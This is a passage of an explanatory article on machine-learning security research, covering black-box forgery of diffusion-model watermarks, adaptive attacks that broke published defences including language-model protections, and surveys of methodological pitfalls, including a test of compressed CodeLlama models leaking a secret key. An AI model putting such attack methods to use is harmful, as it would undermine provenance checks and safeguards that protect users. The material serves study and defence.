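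*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024), which Quiring co-supervised, shows that an attacker can forge a watermark without the company's model. She takes one watermarked picture generated by another customer and runs it backwards through a different, publicly available model. The noise she recovers is often close enough to the original for a forgery. She can generate a new picture from it, with any content she likes, or adjust an existing photograph until it leads back to similar noise. In the paper's example, a photograph of the moon landing passes as an AI picture made by an innocent user.

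The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to attack two watermarking schemes on four other models. With Gaussian Shading, which can also identify the customer, the detector accepted at least 95% of altered photographs on every model. With Tree-Ring, which only marks a picture as generated, it accepted at least 84% on three models but 23% on FLUX.1, whose design differs greatly from that of the attacker's model. Generating new pictures raised the FLUX.1 rate to 35%, but the researchers counted a success if any of three attempts passed.

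Müller and colleagues argue that a scheme is discredited even if only a fifth of forgeries succeed. That is fair if the attacker wants to cast doubt on watermarks in general, but less convincing if she needs one particular photograph to pass as watermarked. The highest success rates also came with somewhat reduced image quality. By one of the paper's two measures, quality was acceptable only up to 100 rounds of adjustment, at which point the success rate for Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1 was 86%.

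A stricter detector would not help, because a watermark has to survive ordinary treatment such as compression or added noise, after which genuine pictures match the pattern no better than the forgeries do. In later work by other researchers, *SemBind* (2026) proposes a defence and uses these forgery attacks as its threat model. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) points out that the earlier work gave little insight into when forgery succeeds, and derives a minimum distortion that an attacker of this kind can't avoid.

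### The case for worst-case tests

Attackers who adapt have continued to beat published defences, including those of language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against two well-known protections. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) counts twenty defences that were broken in that study and one other.

Defenders are poor judges of what an attacker will find out, which is a strong reason to test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it, even if few real ones do. Training data can leak, and the team that beat PEberus needed only 741 queries because it had rehearsed on its own models. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge doesn't depend on a guess about what attackers will learn. A researcher who claims that an attack is dangerous, however, has to show that it works with the knowledge and access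 a real attacker would have.

Tests in the feature space are useful too. They are quick, and for images they often need no further translation. They also help build real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, used the detector's feature space to decide which pieces of code to transplant. Quiring says that feature-space research has given a good understanding of how vulnerable learning methods are.

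Feature-space analysis can also provide a guarantee, which failed attacks cannot, however many there are. Every file that fools a classifier has a feature vector that fools it. If a defender proves that no vector within a certain region fools the classifier, then no file with a vector in that region can fool it. Choosing the region is difficult. Researchers usually allow only small changes to the vector, which makes sense for pictures because people overlook such changes. In the experiment on source code, changing fewer than five lines often altered half of the features, which is far outside any such region. A system could therefore be provably robust to small changes and still attribute code to the wrong programmer.

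Quiring therefore wants research on defences to start from the problem space as well. The attacker has to keep her file working and plausible, and a defender who considers these constraints can choose features that are harder for her to change.

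## How security research overstates its results

Researchers can choose a realistic attacker and still publish a misleading result, because the result also depends on their data, how they divide it for training and testing, and what they measure. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues describe ten common pitfalls of this kind and check how often they occur in leading research. They posted the paper in 2020 and published it in 2022 at the USENIX Security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. Two magazine versions followed, *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2023) and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024).

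### Ten pitfalls

Two of the pitfalls arise while researchers collect data. Sampling bias means the data don't represent what the system will process in use. Label inaccuracy means some examples are mislabeled, which is common with malware because virus scanners often disagree. Researchers can partly repair bad labels. When Arp and colleagues flipped 9.7% of the labels in a malware collection, an existing cleaning method detected 84% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the others.

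Three pitfalls concern design and training. In data snooping, the model benefits from information it wouldn't have in practice, for example when researchers use the test data to choose features, or train a malware detector on samples newer than the ones they test it on. A spurious correlation gives the model a shortcut. If most attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, the model may learn to recognise the addresses instead of the attacks. Biased parameter selection means tuning settings, such as the threshold for an alarm, on the test data. Researchers can prevent this by using a separate validation set.

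Three more pitfalls occur in evaluation. Researchers use an inappropriate baseline when they compare a new method with too few alternatives, often leaving out the simple ones. An inappropriate performance measure hides something that matters in use, such as the number of false alarms. Researchers commit the base-rate fallacy when they interpret a measure without considering how rare attacks are.

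The last two concern deployment. In a lab-only evaluation, researchers never test the system under realistic conditions or discuss what might go wrong there. An inappropriate threat model ignores attacks on the learning system itself. On threat models, the paper gives the same advice as Quiring, which is to assume an attacker who adapts and, where possible, knows everything about the system.

### The base-rate example

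Take the detector from Quiring's thesis that catches 99% of malware and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless files. If a company runs it on 100 malicious files and 10,000 harmless ones, only 99 of its 199 alarms are correct. This share, about 50%, is called precision. In general,

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of files that are malicious, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. With a thousand harmless files for each malicious one, its precision would be 9%. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct at a ratio of a hundred to one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%.

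Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, is even less informative here. The detector gets 9,999 of the 10,100 files right, one fewer than a program that never raises an alarm.

Many papers report a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Neither rate depends on how common malware is, so an unusable detector can still have an excellent curve. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall (another name for the detection rate), but precision is only meaningful if the test data contain a realistic share of attacks. The Microsoft contest that PEberus won allowed false alarms on up to 1% of harmless files, which would be far too many for most networks if malware is this rare.

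### Thirty papers and their authors

To find out how common the pitfalls are, Arp and colleagues selected 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. Machine learning played a prominent part in each, and the topics ranged from malware to game bots. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. When they remained unsure, they decided in the paper's favour. The reviewers' agreement before settling disputes was 0.832, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable.

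Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. Unsuitable threat models, lab-only evaluations and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

The team then wrote to 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. On average, they named 2.8 pitfalls and agreed with 63% of the team's findings. Those who replied may have been more sympathetic than those who didn't, but their admission of flaws in their own published work is still meaningful evidence.

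Among the authors, 77% said the base-rate fallacy was frequent in security papers, while the reviewers found it clearly present in only 10% of the sample. When asked whether data snooping was easy to avoid, 44% of the authors neither agreed nor disagreed, which may mean they were unsure what the term covers.

### What happens without the shortcut

Four case studies show how much a pitfall can distort a result. One uses AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by ten or more virus scanners come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this ends up with harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

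Arp and colleagues first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. The detection rate of DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, fell from 96% to 85%, so it missed about four times as many malicious apps. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first dataset, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

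DREBIN did well on the mixed data largely because it could tell the markets apart. The paper's appendix makes it unlikely that malware on Google Play is simply harder to detect because it has to get past the market's own checks. When the harmless and malicious apps came from the same Chinese market, DREBIN caught even less of the malware, 80% in one market and 76% in another.

Two other case studies compare a complex system with a simple one. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in C and C++ code. At the same false-alarm rate, it found 82% of the flawed snippets, while a linear model that only counts short runs of symbols found 96% with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. The data contained giveaways. For example, 115 of the 116 snippets that reserved a memory buffer of size 32 were harmless. VulDeePecker also cuts each snippet to 50 symbols and replaces numbers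 with placeholders, which can make it impossible to tell whether a program's data fit into the buffer.

Kitsune detects attacks on networks by computing 115 features for each data packet and passing them through 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts packets over ten seconds and raises an alarm if the number is unusual. When both methods raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%. Arp and colleagues don't believe that counting packets would catch the recorded infection on a real network. The attack was so conspicuous in the recording that the test couldn't show whether Kitsune's complexity was worthwhile.

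### Quiring's own data

For the remaining case study, the team used the 1,632 Code Jam programs on which Quiring had tested his attack on authorship attribution. Contestants work under time pressure, so most keep a personal template of useful code and paste it into every solution, whether they need it or not. A model can identify a programmer from this template without learning her coding style.

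In his thesis, Quiring tested the models on a challenge they hadn't trained on, which kept them from relying on the content of a task. He also reformatted all the code and expanded the macros that some contestants define to save time. But these precautions leave unused functions and type definitions in the files, and separating the challenges doesn't help when the same template appears in all of them.

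When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from only the test files, the accuracy of both attribution systems fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% lower than originally. The original models had relied heavily on templates, but retraining without them preserved most of the accuracy. The accuracies of 90% and 88% in the thesis are therefore probably somewhat too high, but still informative.

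It is harder to say what this means for the attack. Edits based on template information, such as a target's usual variable names and type definitions, made up 38% of the impersonation edits against one system and 48% against the other. The attacker may therefore have partly imitated habits that the programmers show only in contests. The published success rates don't show whether a model trained on cleaned code would be easier or harder to fool.

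The contest data may also have affected the test of whether people notice the edits. In several cases, participants took unused type definitions for signs of tampering. Pasted templates leave such definitions behind, so genuine programs may also have looked suspicious, making the altered ones harder to spot.

### Nine pitfalls with language models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz and colleagues applied the same approach to research with large language models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024. From more than 1,000 candidates, they kept the 72 security papers whose main contribution depended on such a model. Two members of a team of fifteen reviewed each paper. The table combines counts from *Chasing Shadows* and its conference slides, and includes cases the reviewers rated as partly or likely present.

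| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected (of 72) | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on web data without checking for tampering | 21 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data during training | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | Researchers train a model on the output of language models | 13 | 0 |
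| Spurious correlations | The model relies on a shortcut | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it is lost | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers rely on one fixed or vague prompt, though wording affects results | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings to models they haven't tested | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | Readers can't tell exactly which model version researchers used | 62 | 0 |

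Every paper had at least one pitfall fully or partly present. The counts add up to 261 cases, of which the papers discussed 41, or 15.7%. In at least 74 of the 261, the reviewers had no explicit evidence and rated the pitfall as likely.

Evertz and colleagues also ran four case studies, including one on model ambiguity. Companies can update a model without changing its name, and an earlier paper on detecting hateful posts had named its model only as GPT-4. The team repeated that paper's experiment with several versions. Accuracy was 88.7% with one version of GPT-4 and 77.2% with another, and the share of hateful posts detected fell from 82% to 41%. With GPT-4.1, accuracy was 82.5%. The newer versions had a higher threshold for classifying a post as hateful.

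Open models vary too, because providers compress them to save memory. In a test with 1,000 attempts to extract a secret key, an 8-bit version of CodeLlama from the provider Ollama leaked the key 14% of the time, and one from TheBloke leaked it 63% of the time. Evertz and colleagues suggest that strong compression makes models more vulnerable, but the results were mixed. Ollama's CodeLlama leaked most often in its 2-bit version (70%), while Ollama's Llama 2 leaked least often in its 2-bit version (1.6%). These results illustrate the surrogate fallacy.

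To measure the effect of data leakage, they trained a model to find vulnerable code and added part of the test data to the training data. Adding a fifth of the test data raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. They then looked for leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 functions and 100 notes by programmers about code changes from a public collection, gave each model the first half of each text, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them. The team concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case but couldn't rule it out. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the test would miss some kinds of leakage.

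Context truncation cuts off code that is too long for a model to read. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common collections are longer than 512 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes). Of 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities, eight used at least one model that could read no more than that. In one real flaw in the PostgreSQL database, the faulty line begins at token 692, so it would be cut off. Current general-purpose models accept much longer inputs, so this is mainly a problem for small specialised models.

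In the study of model collapse, the researchers trained a small model on 50,000 samples of Python code, had it generate a new set, trained the next model on that set, and continued for ten generations. The code became steadily less predictable to the original model, and the variation grew. But each new model was trained only on its predecessor's output. A researcher who trains a model once on a mixture of human and generated code takes a much smaller risk.

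Most of the recommendations are easy to follow. Researchers should record the exact model version, the date they used it and any compression. They should check a sample of machine-made labels by hand, try several prompts, report how many inputs are too long for the model, and limit their claims to the models they tested. To guard against leakage, they should prefer test data published after the model's training ended. If they can't avoid a pitfall, they should discuss it.

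### From a pitfall to an overstated result

Some pitfalls make results look worse or leave them unchanged. Leaked test data usually makes results look better, but a badly chosen prompt can make a model look worse, and so can truncation that removes code the model needs. Leaving out the model's version number doesn't change the result, although it prevents others from reproducing it. Such model ambiguity accounts for 62 of the 261 cases, so the finding that every paper has a pitfall does not mean that every paper overstates its results.

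Some pitfalls are also unavoidable, as both teams acknowledge. For ethical reasons, researchers can't always test an attack on a live network, and companies often don't disclose what they trained their models on. One of the 30 papers in the earlier study is about eliminating experimental bias from malware research, and three members of Arp's team co-wrote it. By the team's own count, it has at least three pitfalls. If specialists writing about bias can't avoid pitfalls, finding one in a paper is weak evidence that the researchers were careless.

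The teams argue that researchers can at least discuss the pitfalls they can't fix. In their ratings, Arp and colleagues counted a pitfall as absent if the authors had corrected for it or narrowed their claims, and were more lenient if the authors had acknowledged it. Evertz and colleagues still counted acknowledged pitfalls, but recorded separately whether the authors had discussed them.

Judging the papers also takes discretion, especially in the later study. Its reviewers' average agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was only 0.28 for data leakage and 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy, two of the three most common pitfalls. The team points out that only 25 of the 648 ratings had to go to a larger group, which shows that reviewers could usually reach a compromise, but a different pair might have reached another one. Reviewers agreed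 more on model ambiguity (0.69) and prompt sensitivity (0.77), so those results are more dependable.

The case studies can't show how much a typical paper overstates its results, because the researchers chose them to show that harm is possible. Arp and colleagues took theirs from areas in which they had published, and say that this is acceptable for a demonstration. Evertz and colleagues write that their experiments illustrate mechanisms and don't provide "generalizable effect sizes", but also call the results "illustrative lower bounds". That second description is too strong, because an example chosen to show an effect may well show a larger one than average, and their own search for leakage in existing models found nothing. To measure the typical overstatement, someone would have to pick papers at random, remove the pitfalls and repeat the experiments, which neither team did.

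Other researchers share this concern. In *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues examined how problems with data collection affect published results and proposed their own checklist. In *Machine learning in computer security is difficult to fix* (2024), a commentary on Arp and colleagues' work, Battista Biggio writes that, despite the impressive performance in many papers, "the reality is quite different". Their agreement makes it more likely that the problem is widespread, but readers can't use it to work out how far to discount a particular figure.

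The two pitfall studies also do not show whether practice has improved. The lowest number of pitfalls found in any paper fell from three to one, and the share of pitfalls that papers discussed fell from 22% to 15.7%. But the later team used a different list of pitfalls, added software-engineering conferences, and counted pitfalls that were only likely to be present, whereas the earlier team gave papers the benefit of the doubt.
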